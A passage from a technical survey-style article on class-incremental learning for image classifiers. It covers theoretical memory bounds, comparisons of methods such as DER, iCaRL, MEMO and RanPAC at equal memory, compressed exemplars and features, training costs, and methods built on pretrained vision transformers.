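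These figures also give a rough estimate of what happens when a fixed memory is divided among more classes. Each class's share halves whenever the number of classes doubles. BiC loses about five points when the share falls from 40 exemplars per class to 20, and about six more when it falls from 20 to 10. Having more classes also makes the task harder, which adds to these losses. The estimate is rough because the experiments kept the share constant from the first step and never went beyond 100 classes, but it suggests why the decline looks gradual. After the first ten classes, the share halves at 20, 40 and 80 classes, and then not until 160.

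Recent work suggests that closing the last part of the gap takes increasingly more memory. In Subedi's 2026 experiment, going from 500 exemplars to 2,000 added about five points per doubling, but the next doubling, to 4,000, added only 3.3. Lanzillotta and colleagues found in 2025 that the gap between head and features also closed only with nearly all the old data in memory.

### Perfect memory

The experiments don't show whether a better method could avoid forgetting with a memory that never grows. Two theoretical papers suggest that no method can do so in every case, though they define the problem differently.

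Knoblauch, Husain and Diethe (2020), in *Optimal Continual Learning has Perfect Memory and is NP-HARD*, start with a test that a network either passes or fails on each step, such as keeping its average error below some limit. Let $S_i$ be the set of all weight settings that pass the test on step $i$. An optimal learner must always have weights that pass on every step so far:

$$\theta_t \in S_1 \cap S_2 \cap \dots \cap S_t .$$

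Suppose the network has a single weight, and any value from 0 to 4 works for the first step. The learner picks 1 and stores nothing else. In the second step, only values from 3 to 6 work. Any value from 3 to 4 would work for both steps, but the learner has no record of the first range. If it moves to 5, it forgets the first step. If it had stored the range 0 to 4, it could have picked a value that works for both.

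Perfect memory in this paper means keeping track of the solutions that are still possible. Two weight settings are equivalent if they are acceptable at exactly the same steps. A learner has perfect memory if, after each step, it can reconstruct at least one setting from every equivalent group that has been acceptable at all steps so far. This doesn't necessarily require storing images, and in the example two numbers are enough. In a real network, the set of acceptable weights has a far more complicated shape, and there may be no short way to describe it.

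Knoblauch and colleagues prove that an optimal learner has perfect memory under certain conditions. The simplest version assumes that for every weight setting, there is a possible step that only this setting and its equivalents pass. A more general version lets several steps together narrow the choice down to one such group, but adds technical conditions on what the learner reconstructs from its memory. (The title's other claim, about NP-hardness, concerns computing time.)

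The proof also places a strong requirement on the learner, which must in effect be able to tell whether any weights still pass every step. The task would be easier if the learner could assume that such weights exist. For example, if only one setting of the weights passed a new step, the learner could adopt it without remembering anything.

The result applies to a learner that must succeed on every allowed sequence of steps. It gives no estimate of how many exemplars CIFAR-100 requires, and it doesn't rule out a small memory that works well on most photographs. Knoblauch and colleagues use it to explain why replay tends to beat weight penalties. Stored examples approximate the old steps, while a penalty relies on an assumption about where the good solutions for old and new steps overlap.

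### A lower bound that grows with the number of tasks

*Memory Bounds for Continual Learning* (Chen, Papadimitriou and Peng, 2022) bounds the memory a learner needs, measured in bits. It notes that its bound grows with the number of tasks, unlike the earlier paper's.

The learner sees $k$ tasks in sequence, each with its own distribution of examples and two possible labels. Some rule in a known family labels all the examples correctly. The learner can draw as many examples as it likes from the current task, but can carry only a limited number of bits to the next. At the end, it must produce a single function that, with 99% probability, mislabels at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the examples from every task. The function isn't given the task an example comes from, so in this respect the problem resembles class-incremental learning.

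Two more quantities describe the difficulty. The number $b$ is how many bits one example takes. The VC dimension $d$ measures how flexible the family of rules is. It is the size of the largest set of examples that the rules can label in every possible way. Chen and colleagues prove that for some families, any learner needs at least

$$C\,\frac{k\,d\,b}{\varepsilon}$$

bits of memory, where $C$ is a constant. The result holds for $\varepsilon$ up to 0.01 and for examples that take enough bits to describe.

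Learning one task to this accuracy takes on the order of $d/\varepsilon$ examples, or $db/\varepsilon$ bits. The bound is $k$ times as much, so in the worst case the learner can do little better than keep a full training set for every task.

This is surprising, because the correct rule takes only about $db$ bits to write down, however many tasks there are. A simplified version of the proof, which uses $k$ cupboards full of objects, shows why the learner needs more memory than that. In each of the first $k$ tasks, the learner sees $d$ objects from a different cupboard, all labelled "keep". It knows that one cupboard is special: only the $d$ objects it saw there should be kept, whereas everything in the other cupboards should be. The last task reveals which cupboard is special by showing other objects from it, labelled "discard".

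The learner must now tell the discarded objects from the ones it saw in that cupboard earlier. The final rule needs to mention only one cupboard, but the learner couldn't know in advance which one, so it had to remember the objects from all of them. It could memorise the discarded objects instead, but in the proof that list is too long to save any memory.

When a learner cuts the cup exemplars in its memory from 200 to 100, the next classes are still unknown. They could be forks, which are easy to tell from cups, or mugs, which are not. The learner may delete the images it would later need to tell cups from mugs.

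For a fixed memory of $M$ bits, one can rearrange the bound to

$$\varepsilon \;\ge\; C\,\frac{k\,d\,b}{M} ,$$

so on the hardest problems, twice as many tasks means at least twice the minimum error that a learner can guarantee, as long as the error stays within the range of the theorem. The total $M$ includes everything the learner carries forward, network weights as well as exemplars.

The theorem shows that hard problems exist, but it doesn't show that classifying photographs is one of them. Images of cups, forks and bicycles have many features in common, so a network can reuse what it learned from one class for the next. The cupboards have no shared features to reuse, so the bound can't predict accuracy on CIFAR-100. It does rule out a general method that handles every sequence of tasks with the bounded memory that iCaRL's definition of class-incremental learning requires.

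The outlook improves greatly if the learner can go through the whole sequence more than once. With $c$ passes, Chen and colleagues give an algorithm that needs about

$$\left(\frac{k}{\varepsilon}\right)^{2/c} d\,b$$

bits, leaving aside factors that depend on $c$ and on logarithms. For 100 tasks and an error of 1%, the first factor is 100 with four passes and 10 with eight. In the single-pass bound, the corresponding factor $k/\varepsilon$ is 10,000.

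The algorithm is a form of boosting. Each pass trains another simple classifier, giving more weight to examples that earlier ones got wrong, and the classifiers then decide the final answer by weighted vote. The learner doesn't have to store the difficult examples, because it sees them again on the next pass and can recognise them using the classifiers it has kept. This works only because the vote can be more complicated than any single rule in the family. Chen and colleagues prove that if the learner must output one of the original rules, the memory needed for some families is again roughly proportional to $kdb/\varepsilon$, reduced only by a factor of about $c^3$.

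In standard class-incremental benchmarks, the full data of an old class never returns. Replay partly makes up for this by revisiting a small sample of that data, which is why Chen and colleagues consider it the most promising existing approach. They also point out that robots and self-driving cars routinely revisit similar surroundings. For example, a kitchen robot that deletes most of its cup images will probably see more cups the next day.

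## Images or networks: comparing methods at equal memory

Chen and colleagues' memory bound counts network weights as well as exemplars, but most class-incremental benchmarks limit only exemplar storage. On CIFAR-100 in ten steps, iCaRL and Dynamically Expandable Representation (DER) may each store 2,000 images, but iCaRL finishes with one network and DER with ten. DER's nine extra networks take up 2.7 times as much space as the images.

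A method that keeps one network could store more exemplars in the memory that other methods use for extra networks. *A Model or 603 Exemplars* therefore compares methods at the same total number of bytes, with the split between networks and images varying by method. Zhou and colleagues use the same procedure in their survey.

### What a network costs in images

The usual network for CIFAR-100, a 32-layer ResNet, has 463,504 weights of four bytes each. A CIFAR image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values, each of which takes one byte. One network therefore costs as much space as

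$$\frac{463{,}504 \times 4}{32 \times 32 \times 3} = \frac{1{,}854{,}016}{3{,}072} \approx 603$$

exemplars. For ImageNet, with a ResNet-18 and images of 224 by 224 pixels, the figure is

$$\frac{11{,}176{,}512 \times 4}{224 \times 224 \times 3} = \frac{44{,}706{,}048}{150{,}528} \approx 297 .$$

The ImageNet network is 24 times as large as the CIFAR one, but the images are 49 times as large, so storing a network takes the memory of about half as many images on ImageNet as on CIFAR.

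On CIFAR-100 in ten steps, the nine extra networks take as much memory as about 5,431 exemplars, so a single-network method with the same memory can store 7,431 in total. In 20 steps, with 19 extra networks, the total rises to 13,466, or 27% of all the training images. The share is much smaller on ImageNet-100, where the total in ten steps is 4,671 exemplars, less than 4% of the training images.

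These rates also depend on how the learner stores weights and images. Two-byte weights would halve a network's memory, to that of about 300 CIFAR images. If the learner instead compressed each image to a tenth of its size, a network would take as much memory as 6,000 images.

### Results at equal memory

The table shows the survey's results when every method uses as much memory by the end as Dynamically Expandable Representation (DER). Each cell gives average incremental accuracy, then final accuracy, in percent. MEMO, which adds only the last layers at each step, stored between 2,652 and 4,771 exemplars, and DER stored 2,000.

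| Method | CIFAR-100, 10 steps | CIFAR-100, 20 steps | ImageNet-100, 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain replay | 70.0 / 55.6 | 74.3 / 61.1 | 67.5 / 53.7 |
| iCaRL | 70.9 / 58.5 | 75.2 / 61.9 | 67.2 / 51.6 |
| BiC | 70.7 / 59.6 | 71.3 / 61.0 | 72.8 / 62.0 |
| Weight aligning | 69.6 / 59.3 | 74.1 / 63.2 | 72.6 / 62.1 |
| FOSTER | 72.3 / 59.4 | 75.1 / 62.8 | 71.6 / 59.9 |
| MEMO | 72.4 / 62.0 | 73.6 / 63.0 | 72.6 / 64.1 |
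| Dynamically Expandable Representation | 71.5 / 60.3 | 70.4 / 57.9 | 75.7 / 67.1 |

At equal memory, the final accuracy of Dynamically Expandable Representation (DER) on CIFAR-100 in ten steps is 1.7 points higher than iCaRL's. With 2,000 exemplars each, DER's lead was 9.1 points. The 1.7-point lead is uncertain because the survey reports two final accuracies for DER with the same number of networks and exemplars, 58.6% and 60.3%, which are also 1.7 points apart.

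With 20 steps of five classes, Dynamically Expandable Representation comes last in the table. Plain replay beats it by more than three points, despite trailing it by 15 when both methods had 2,000 exemplars. iCaRL has the best average accuracy, with FOSTER 0.1 points behind, and weight aligning has the best final accuracy. For the same budget, *A Model or 603 Exemplars* reports an average of 73.2% for MEMO, with iCaRL second at 71.9%. Both papers used a single order of classes, so I would not read much into which method comes first. I am more confident that thousands of extra CIFAR images help accuracy at least as much as 19 extra networks.

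However, the budgets are equal only at the end. After 11 of the 20 steps, Dynamically Expandable Representation has 11 networks and 2,000 exemplars, which together take up as much memory as about 8,000 images, while iCaRL, with a fixed total memory, has room for 13,466 images from the start. In the runs from *A Model or 603 Exemplars*, iCaRL's lead over Dynamically Expandable Representation peaked at 4.3 points after the 11th step and fell to 1.9 by the end. A stricter comparison would let Dynamically Expandable Representation fill its unused memory with exemplars until it needed the space for networks.

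### Larger images favour extra networks

On ImageNet-100, Dynamically Expandable Representation is clearly the most accurate method at equal memory, and iCaRL has the lowest score in the table. But iCaRL's score looks wrong, because increasing its memory from 2,000 to 4,671 exemplars raised its final accuracy by only 0.6 points, while plain replay gained almost 13. Garcia-Castañeda and colleagues also gave iCaRL 4,671 exemplars and measured 59.4%, eight points more than the survey reported. Dynamically Expandable Representation still scored highest in their experiment, at 67.0%.

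On full ImageNet, the memory used by nine extra networks would hold only about 2,700 exemplars beyond the usual 20,000. *A Model or 603 Exemplars* reports a final accuracy of 58.3% for Dynamically Expandable Representation and 43.2% for weight aligning. But Zhao and colleagues reached 55.6% with weight aligning and fewer exemplars, so most of this 15-point gap may come from how weight aligning was trained for the later paper.

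GRACE, a 2026 method, adds a network only when the latest one appears to have no capacity left, and it can use the memory this saves to store more exemplars. On CIFAR-100 in ten steps, it kept five networks, which left room for 5,017 exemplars. Its final accuracy rose from 60.8% with 2,000 exemplars to 65.3%, which was 3.7 points higher than the next best method, MEMO. On ImageNet-100 in 20 steps, it kept 12 networks and 4,374 exemplars and reached 68.8%, compared with 64.6% for Dynamically Expandable Representation.

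In these tests, therefore, storing some extra networks and some extra images works better than using all the extra memory for one or the other. GRACE determines during training whether to keep each network, so the number of exemplars that will fit in memory can't be known in advance. Garcia-Castañeda and colleagues set the exemplar budget by the final number of networks.

### The area under the accuracy curve

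These comparisons all use the budget that suits Dynamically Expandable Representation. To cover a range of budgets, *A Model or 603 Exemplars* proposes running each method at several memory sizes, plotting its average incremental accuracy against memory in megabytes, and using the area under the curve as the measure.

On CIFAR-100, the memory budgets range from 7.6 MB, enough for one ResNet-32 and 2,000 exemplars, to 23.5 MB. As the budget grows, single-network methods store more exemplars. Methods that add networks have to use smaller ones at the lower budgets. Dynamically Expandable Representation uses ten networks with two convolutional layers each at 7.6 MB, and ten 14-layer ResNets at 12.4 MB.

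A method that averaged 70% at every budget would have an area of 0.70 × 15.9 MB ≈ 11.1. Dividing a published area by the width of the range therefore gives the method's accuracy averaged over all the budgets. The next table shows these averages for the survey's results.

| Method | CIFAR-100: area | CIFAR-100: mean accuracy | ImageNet-100: area | ImageNet-100: mean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
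| FOSTER | 11.12 | 69.9% | 638.7 | 67.7% |
| MEMO | 10.85 | 68.2% | 713.0 | 75.5% |
| iCaRL | 10.81 | 68.0% | 607.1 | 64.3% |
| Weight aligning | 10.80 | 67.9% | 666.0 | 70.6% |
| Dynamically Expandable Representation | 10.74 | 67.5% | 699.0 | 74.0% |
| Plain replay | 10.49 | 66.0% | 553.6 | 58.6% |
| PODNet | 9.42 | 59.2% | 701.8 | 74.3% |

The methods' ranking changes a great deal. On CIFAR-100, the first five methods are within 2.4 points of each other, and iCaRL is slightly ahead of DER, although DER leads iCaRL in final accuracy. On ImageNet-100, iCaRL trails DER by almost ten points, and PODNet rises from last place to second.

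Image size is only part of the reason. The CIFAR-100 test starts with no classes, while the ImageNet-100 test starts with 50, which suits PODNet. But Dynamically Expandable Representation also led on ImageNet-100 in ten equal steps, so the starting point can't explain its whole advantage.

On CIFAR-100 with 7.6 MB, Dynamically Expandable Representation (DER) averages about 54% accuracy, compared with about 65% for weight aligning, because DER's ten tiny networks learn poor features. By 12.4 MB, the methods that add networks are ahead. On ImageNet-100, DER and weight aligning are within about a point of each other at the smallest budget, 329 MB, which allows ten networks with four convolutional layers each.

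The area under the accuracy-memory curve depends on the chosen range of budgets. On ImageNet-100 the range extends to 1,273 MB, beyond the 755 MB that Dynamically Expandable Representation normally needs. If a device's memory is known, the accuracy at that budget is more useful than the area.

A learner can also use extra memory for one larger network. *A Model or 603 Exemplars* replaced the 32-layer network with versions of 44, 56 and 110 layers, removing exemplars to keep total memory the same. At 23.5 MB, the benefit of adding exemplars eventually levelled off, and a larger network became the better use of memory. At 12.4 MB, there was no consistent pattern.

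### Smaller pictures

So far, every exemplar has been a full-size, uncompressed image. Pelosin and Torsello (2021), in *Smaller Is Better*, reduced images to 8 by 8 pixels before storing them. An 8 by 8 colour image takes 192 bytes, so 16 of them fit in the space of one CIFAR image. They used GDumb, which trains a new network on the memory alone, and reduced the test images to the same size.

| Dataset and memory | Full-size exemplars that fit | 8 × 8 exemplars that fit | Final accuracy, full size | Final accuracy, 8 × 8 |
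|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 600 KiB | 200 | 3,200 | 35.0% | 55.5% |
| CIFAR-10, 3 MiB | 1,024 | 16,384 | 61.3% | 73.1% |
| CIFAR-100, 3 MiB | 1,024 | 16,384 | 17.1% | 38.5% |
| CIFAR-100, 6 MiB | 2,048 | 32,768 | 25.7% | 45.1% |
| ImageNet-100, 12 MiB | 1,024 | whole training set | 13.0% | 33.6% |
| ImageNet-100, 24 MiB | 2,048 | whole training set | 21.6% | 33.6% |

With 6 MiB of memory on CIFAR-100, shrinking the stored images lets the learner keep two thirds of the training set and raises accuracy by 19 points. With 600 KiB on CIFAR-10, even images of 2 by 2 pixels do better than full-size ones. They take 12 bytes each, so the entire training set fits.

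Pelosin and Torsello tested whether shrinking the images helps in itself, for instance by smoothing out distracting detail. It did not help when they held the number of exemplars constant, so the benefit comes from storing more exemplars.

This version of ImageNet-100 has 50,000 training images of 64 by 64 pixels, which all fit into 12 MiB when shrunk to 8 by 8. Doubling the memory to 24 MiB at that resolution therefore leaves accuracy at 33.6%. It would be better to use the 24 MiB to store the whole set at 12 by 12 pixels.

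This approach may also work better with GDumb than with a method that also trains on full-size images of new classes. Such a method would mix blurred images of old classes, such as cups, with sharp images of new ones, such as forks, in the same batch, and the network might learn to tell them apart by their sharpness.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues make the same basic trade in *Memory Replay with Data Compression* (2022) by compressing the stored images. Compressing images to a quarter of their size lets the same memory hold four times as many, which helps until the lost detail outweighs the added variety.

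### Storing features instead of images

A learner can also store a network layer's output for each image. The 32-layer ResNet's final feature vector has 64 numbers, which take up 256 bytes, a twelfth of the size of a CIFAR image. Zhou and colleagues compared several ways to use 12.78 MB on CIFAR-100. Alongside the network itself, that budget has room for 3,759 images or 45,108 feature vectors, enough for 90% of the training set.

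Storing only features worked less well than storing images, even though more of them fit in the same memory, because features go out of date as the feature extractor changes. A mixture of 2,000 images and 21,108 feature vectors performed about as well as images alone. Zhou and colleagues also tried storing a generative model that produces artificial images of old classes, but this failed because the generator forgot too.

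REMIND freezes the early layers after the first step so that its stored features don't become outdated. It compresses and stores the outputs of those layers, and trains only the later layers on them. On full ImageNet, its stored features took 2 GB, while the 20,000 images other methods keep take 3 GB. Its final top-five accuracy was 79.4%, compared with 81.1% for weight aligning.

*FETCH* (Weißflog, Protzel and Neubert, 2024) combined this idea with GDumb. Its early layers come from a network pretrained on other images and never change. FETCH compresses their outputs, stores them, and retrains the later layers from scratch on the memory.

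Quantisation was the most successful compression method that Weißflog and colleagues tested, and one of the simplest. It divides the range of possible values into $k$ equal intervals and stores only which interval each number falls into. With $k = 8$, a number takes three bits instead of 32. They held the memory at 10,000 exemplars and found that features stored with 8 to 16 intervals gave nearly the same accuracy as uncompressed features and took up over 85% less space.

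They then fixed the memory at 4 MiB for CIFAR-10 and 6 MiB for CIFAR-100 and varied how much they compressed the exemplars. In most configurations, accuracy first rose as more exemplars fitted in memory, then fell as their quality became too poor. The best compression level depended on the method. In some configurations, keeping only the largest values and setting the rest to zero reduced accuracy from the start.

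Without compression, the features took up more space than the images, since each number takes four bytes and a colour value only one, but accuracy was still higher with features because of the pretraining. In a comparison on CIFAR-10 with 1.536 MB of memory, enough for 500 images, FETCH with a pretrained encoder outperformed the 8 by 8 images of Pelosin and Torsello. Without the outside data, FETCH's simple quantisation performed about as well as REMIND.

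With a large memory, plain GDumb overtook FETCH on CIFAR-10. FETCH's frozen layers limit what the network can learn, which matters more once there are enough images to train a whole network well. On CIFAR-100, though, the frozen layers helped at every memory size tested.

### What training costs

Methods given equal memory can take different amounts of time to train. On CIFAR-100 in 20 steps, a learner with 2,000 exemplars trains on 4,500 images per step. With a full memory of 13,466 exemplars, it trains on almost 16,000, so each pass over the data takes 3.5 times as many updates. Zhou and colleagues measured running times on one graphics processor and found that the extra exemplars lengthened training drastically.

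Harun, Gallardo and colleagues (2023), in *How Efficient Are Today's Continual Learning Algorithms?*, counted the updates that published methods need to learn ImageNet in ten steps. One update is one backward pass for one image. The counts for the incremental methods leave out the first step. The reference for comparison is a ResNet-18 trained once on all 1,000 classes.

| Method | Updates | Compared with joint training |
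|---|---|---|
| Joint training | 115 million | 1.00 |
| REMIND | 59 million | 0.51 |
| iCaRL | 80 million | 0.69 |
| EEIL | 93 million | 0.81 |
| BiC | 120 million | 1.04 |
| Weight aligning | 133 million | 1.16 |
| Dynamically Expandable Representation | 213 million | 1.85 |

BiC, weight aligning and Dynamically Expandable Representation were the most accurate incremental methods apart from REMIND, but all three needed more updates than training once on all the data. Dynamically Expandable Representation needs even more compute than its number of updates suggests, because by the tenth step every image has to pass through ten extractors.

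Harun and colleagues argue that an incremental method that costs more than ordinary training is hard to justify. That depends on when one needs the model. A single round of training at the end provides no classifier for the first 900 classes in the meantime. Retraining from scratch after each of the nine later steps, on 20%, 30% and finally 100% of the data, would take about

$$(0.2 + 0.3 + \dots + 1.0) \times 115 \text{ million} \approx 620 \text{ million}$$

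updates. Dynamically Expandable Representation needs a third of that and weight aligning about a fifth. The saving is real for a learner that must be up to date after every step, but someone who can wait should store the data and train once.

### Is storage really the limit?

Harun and colleagues also found that the usual memory limit doesn't count most of the data these methods keep on disk. The 20,000 ImageNet exemplars take 3 GB, but during a step the methods also keep all the images of the 100 new classes, which take another 19 GB. The total of 22 GB is seven times the official limit. REMIND needs only 2.05 GB because it doesn't have to hold all of a step's images at once.

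A device with room for 19 GB of new images could store far more than 3 GB of old ones, at least between steps, but it would have to clear that space before the next batch arrived. Smaller batches would reduce peak storage, but Harun and colleagues note that many methods forget severely unless the batches are large.

A company with servers can easily store even the full data. All the training images of CIFAR-100 take 154 MB, and uncompressed ImageNet takes 193 GB. Harun and colleagues accept that storage may not matter in industry and consider computing time the most important constraint. A learner that can keep every image is still limited by how many old ones it has time to train on again, so Prabhu and colleagues studied methods under a fixed computing budget in 2023.

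A large enough memory would also close the gap that Lanzillotta and colleagues measured between a network's head and its features. If storage is cheap, keeping the old data is simpler than designing a method to make up for losing it.

One reason to limit memory is that robots, phones, household appliances and headsets have limited storage and must learn without a data centre. But the standard comparisons set the wrong limit for the smallest devices. Pelosin and Torsello point out that papers focus on memories of 300 to 600 KiB while using classifiers that take up several megabytes and need gigabytes of working memory to train. A ResNet-18 takes up 45 MB, 73 times as much as a 600 KiB memory.

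For such devices they suggest multiplying each image by a fixed random matrix, which reduces it to 128 numbers, and training a small two-layer network on the result. With 600 KiB on CIFAR-10, this reached 43.0%, compared with 35.0% for GDumb with full-size images and a ResNet-18. Using 8 by 8 images did better, at 55.5%, but also relied on the large network.

The second reply is that, for privacy reasons, a hospital with terabytes of free space may still have to delete its patients' scans. Converting a network's size into an equivalent number of images is then meaningless, because the learner may keep as many networks as it likes but no images. Stored features may be more acceptable because they don't show the patient directly, but that depends on how much of the original image someone could reconstruct from them.

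## Pretrained networks: class summaries in place of stored images

A hospital that must delete its scans can't replay them, but it can start from a network pretrained on millions of other images. If it freezes that network's feature extractor, the features can't drift. iCaRL stores exemplars partly because it has to recompute its class means after every step. With a frozen extractor, a class mean computed once stays correct, so the hospital can delete the images used to compute it.

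Most of this work uses ViT-B/16, a vision transformer. It cuts an image into patches of 16 by 16 pixels, turns each patch into a vector, and repeatedly updates every vector using the others. It outputs 768 features per image. Researchers usually pretrain it on ImageNet-21k, a larger version of ImageNet with about 21,000 classes. Its 84 million weights take up 336 MB, more than twice as much as all the training images of CIFAR-100. A method that trains a small network from scratch could store the whole dataset in the same total memory, so the fair comparisons are between methods that share the same pretrained network.

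### One mean per class

The simplest method classifies by class means, as iCaRL does, but averages all of a class's training images instead of a few exemplars. It compares a test image with each mean by direction alone. Adding a class requires no training, and the order in which classes arrive doesn't affect the means. Each mean has 768 four-byte numbers and so takes 3,072 bytes, the same as one CIFAR image.

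In *RanPAC*, McDonnell, Gong and colleagues (2023) tested this on CIFAR-100 in ten steps and got a final accuracy of 83.4%. Dynamically Expandable Representation reached 65.3% with 2,000 exemplars and ten networks trained from scratch. Most of the difference must come from the pretraining, since the classifier is very simple.

Class means are much less accurate on some other datasets. The table gives final accuracies in percent after ten steps, with the parts of RanPAC added one at a time. ImageNet-R contains drawings, paintings and other renditions of 200 ImageNet classes, and ImageNet-A contains photographs that networks tend to misclassify. The last column gives the accuracy of a network whose weights were all trained further on every class at once.

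| Dataset | Class means | With a shared matrix | And random features | And adapters (full RanPAC) | Joint training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 83.4 | 87.0 | 89.0 | 92.2 | 93.8 |
| 200 bird species | 85.1 | 86.8 | 88.7 | 90.3 | 90.5 |
| ImageNet-R | 61.2 | 67.6 | 71.8 | 77.9 | 86.6 |
| ImageNet-A | 49.3 | 54.4 | 58.2 | 62.4 | 70.8 |
| Car models | 37.7 | 62.2 | 66.0 | 77.5 | 86.9 |

### RanPAC: a shared matrix and random features

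McDonnell and colleagues found that the means of different classes often point in nearly the same direction. Suppose each training image has two features, with two cups at (2, 2) and (6, 2) and two plates at (2, 1) and (6, 1). Only the second feature separates the classes, but the first is larger on average and varies more. The mean cup is (4, 2) and the mean plate is (4, 1). The plate at (2, 1) points in the same direction as the mean cup, and the cup at (6, 2) is closer in direction to the mean plate. Assigning each image to the class whose mean is closest in direction therefore gets two of the four wrong.

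RanPAC corrects for this with a matrix that records how the features vary together. If $h$ is an image's feature vector, the learner keeps two kinds of sums:

$$G = \sum_{\text{all images}} h\,h^\top, \qquad c_y = \sum_{\text{images of class } y} h ,$$

and scores each class by

$$s_y = h^\top (G + \lambda I)^{-1} c_y .$$

This is ridge regression, which finds the linear classifier that minimizes the squared error on the labels plus a penalty on large weights. Here $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty, and $I$ is the identity matrix. In the example with $\lambda = 0$, the weight vector becomes (−0.07, 0.57) for cups and (0.14, −0.14) for plates. The two vectors now point in almost opposite directions, and the classifier gets three of the four images right.

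RanPAC also replaces the 768 features with 10,000 random ones. It multiplies the original features by a fixed random matrix, then sets negative results to zero. Each new feature is active only when a certain random mixture of the old ones is positive, so a linear classifier can respond to combinations of features. Without setting negative values to zero, the new features would be weighted sums of the old ones, which a linear classifier can already form, and McDonnell and colleagues found no gain however many they added.

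A full run goes as follows:

1. In the first step only, RanPAC trains a small number of extra weights inside the network, called adapters, using a temporary head. It then discards that head and freezes everything.
2. In every step, it computes the random features of each new image and adds them to $G$ and to the image's class sum.
3. It deletes the images, chooses $\lambda$ and solves for the classifier.

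Because $G$ and the class sums are plain sums, the classifier is identical to one fitted on all the data at once, apart from the choice of $\lambda$. After the first step, later classes can't damage the features or the stored sums. Accuracy still falls as classes are added, because the classifier has more of them to tell apart.

Each class sum takes 40 KB, about as much as 13 CIFAR images. The matrix $G$ doesn't grow with the number of classes, but with 10,000 features it has 100 million entries and takes 400 MB, or 200 MB if the learner stores each symmetric pair once. Even 200 MB is more than all the CIFAR-100 training images take up. The learner doesn't need $G$ to classify images, but it must keep the matrix as long as more classes may arrive. RanPAC therefore suits a learner that isn't allowed to keep images better than one that has no room for them, unless it uses fewer random features.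 With 2,000 features, $G$ takes 16 MB.

### Prompts and adapters

Other methods keep training a small part of the network throughout. Prompts are trained vectors that the learner feeds to the transformer along with the image patches, while the original weights stay frozen. Learning to Prompt (L2P) keeps a pool of prompts and selects the ones that best match each image. Adapters are small trained layers or small trained changes to existing layers.

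L2P trains between 0.3 and 0.5 million parameters, which take up to 2 MB. Each new class also adds a weight vector to the head. Methods that train separate prompts or adapters for each step also use more memory as the number of steps grows.

In the comparison by McDonnell and colleagues, the extra training gained only one to three points over class means on CIFAR-100, where L2P reached 84.6% and CODA-Prompt, a later prompt method, reached 86.3%. On the 200 bird species, L2P scored 65.2%, twenty points below class means.

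Part of the problem is that these methods train the head in steps, and it again favours recent classes. *Beyond Point-wise Neural Collapse* (Yi, Xu and colleagues, 2026) replaced CODA-Prompt's head with class means. Final accuracy rose from 70.0% to 84.2% on the bird dataset learned in 20 steps, but fell from 87.0% to 86.2% on CIFAR-100.

Training prompts also brings back feature drift, even though the original weights never change. Yi and colleagues measured how much the features of the first classes changed after later steps, using a distance that ignores simple shifts, rotations and changes of scale. On CIFAR-100, this distance exceeded their threshold of 0.1 in the second step and rose to between 0.35 and 0.40. Moving every class mean by the same amount would not have repaired this distortion.

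Prompt methods do worse when classes arrive in small steps. *Random Representations Outperform Online Continually Learned Representations* started with two classes and added one at a time, and most prompt methods collapsed. The paper's explanation is that prompts trained to separate only two classes learn little that helps with later ones. A linear classifier on the frozen features, which needs the class means and one shared covariance matrix, still reached 86.8% on CIFAR-100.

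The same problem can affect RanPAC, because its adapters are trained only on the first step. An improved version of RanPAC scored 89.4% on CIFAR-100 in this test, but on car models it scored 57.3%, against 67.1% for the linear classifier with no adapters. The first step contains only two car models, which are probably too few to adapt a network for the rest.

### Gaussian summaries and sampled features

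A class mean doesn't capture how much the class's features vary. If the learner also stores their spread, it can sample artificial features for old classes and train the head on them together with features from new classes. This works like replay, but with sampled features instead of stored images.

Jiang and colleagues use this approach for their radio transmitters. They describe each transmitter's features with two Gaussian distributions. To produce an artificial feature vector, they pick one of the two according to its weight and draw each of the 132 features independently. Each Gaussian needs a mean and a variance per feature and one weight, so a class takes

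$$2 \times (2 \times 132 + 1) \times 4 = 2{,}120 \text{ bytes}.$$

They also train a 4.8 KB adapter in each step and merge the adapters by distillation, because they don't know which step a test signal belongs to. The summaries stay valid because they describe the frozen extractor's output before it reaches any adapter.

With ten transmitters per step, the final accuracy was 97.9%, compared with 94.3% for iCaRL. However, forgetting doesn't lower scores much on this benchmark. With 100 transmitters per step, training without any countermeasure to forgetting still reached 94.5%.

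Drawing each feature independently ignores how features vary together. Storing a full covariance matrix for each class preserves this information, but with 768 features the matrix takes 2.4 MB. That is as much space as 768 CIFAR images, more than the 500 training images in a CIFAR-100 class. SLCA, which trains the whole transformer at a low learning rate and then corrects its head, keeps such a matrix for every class. It reached 91.5% accuracy on CIFAR-100, slightly below RanPAC.

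The next table compares the storage, at four bytes per number.

| What the learner keeps | Per class | Shared by all classes |
|---|---|---|
| Class mean, 768 features | 3 KB | – |
| Class sum in RanPAC, 10,000 features | 40 KB | 400 MB |
| Full covariance matrix, 768 features | 2.4 MB | – |
| Two simple Gaussians, 132 features | 2 KB | – |
| 20 CIFAR exemplars | 61 KB | – |
| 20 exemplars of 224 by 224 pixels | 3 MB | – |

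### Replay and class structure on the same pretrained network

Replay methods can also use a pretrained network. In 2026, Yi and colleagues compared several replay methods with their own method, using ten steps and a ViT-B/16 pretrained on ImageNet-21k for all of them. Each cell gives average incremental accuracy, then final accuracy, in percent.

| Method | Stored images per class | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-R |
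|---|---|---|---|
| iCaRL | 20 | 82.46 / 73.87 | 72.42 / 60.67 |
| MEMO | 20 | 84.08 / 75.79 | 74.80 / 66.62 |
| Dynamically Expandable Representation | 20 | 86.04 / 77.93 | 80.48 / 74.32 |
| FOSTER | 20 | 89.87 / 84.91 | 81.34 / 74.48 |
| SEMA | 0 | 92.56 / 88.16 | 80.51 / 73.83 |
| SEMA with Yi and colleagues' classifier | about 18.5 to 19 | 94.25 / 90.58 | 81.70 / 75.95 |

They build on SEMA, which adds adapters as needed and stores no images, and add several cluster centres to each class's single mean. If half the photographs show cups from the side and half from above, the mean lies between the two groups and may represent neither. Their classifier therefore finds about 19 clusters in each class and averages an image's similarity to the class mean with its similarity to the nearest cluster centre.

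It also keeps one image for each centre to track the drift that adapters cause. After each step, it runs that image through the updated network and moves the centre according to how far the image's features have moved. It never trains on these images.

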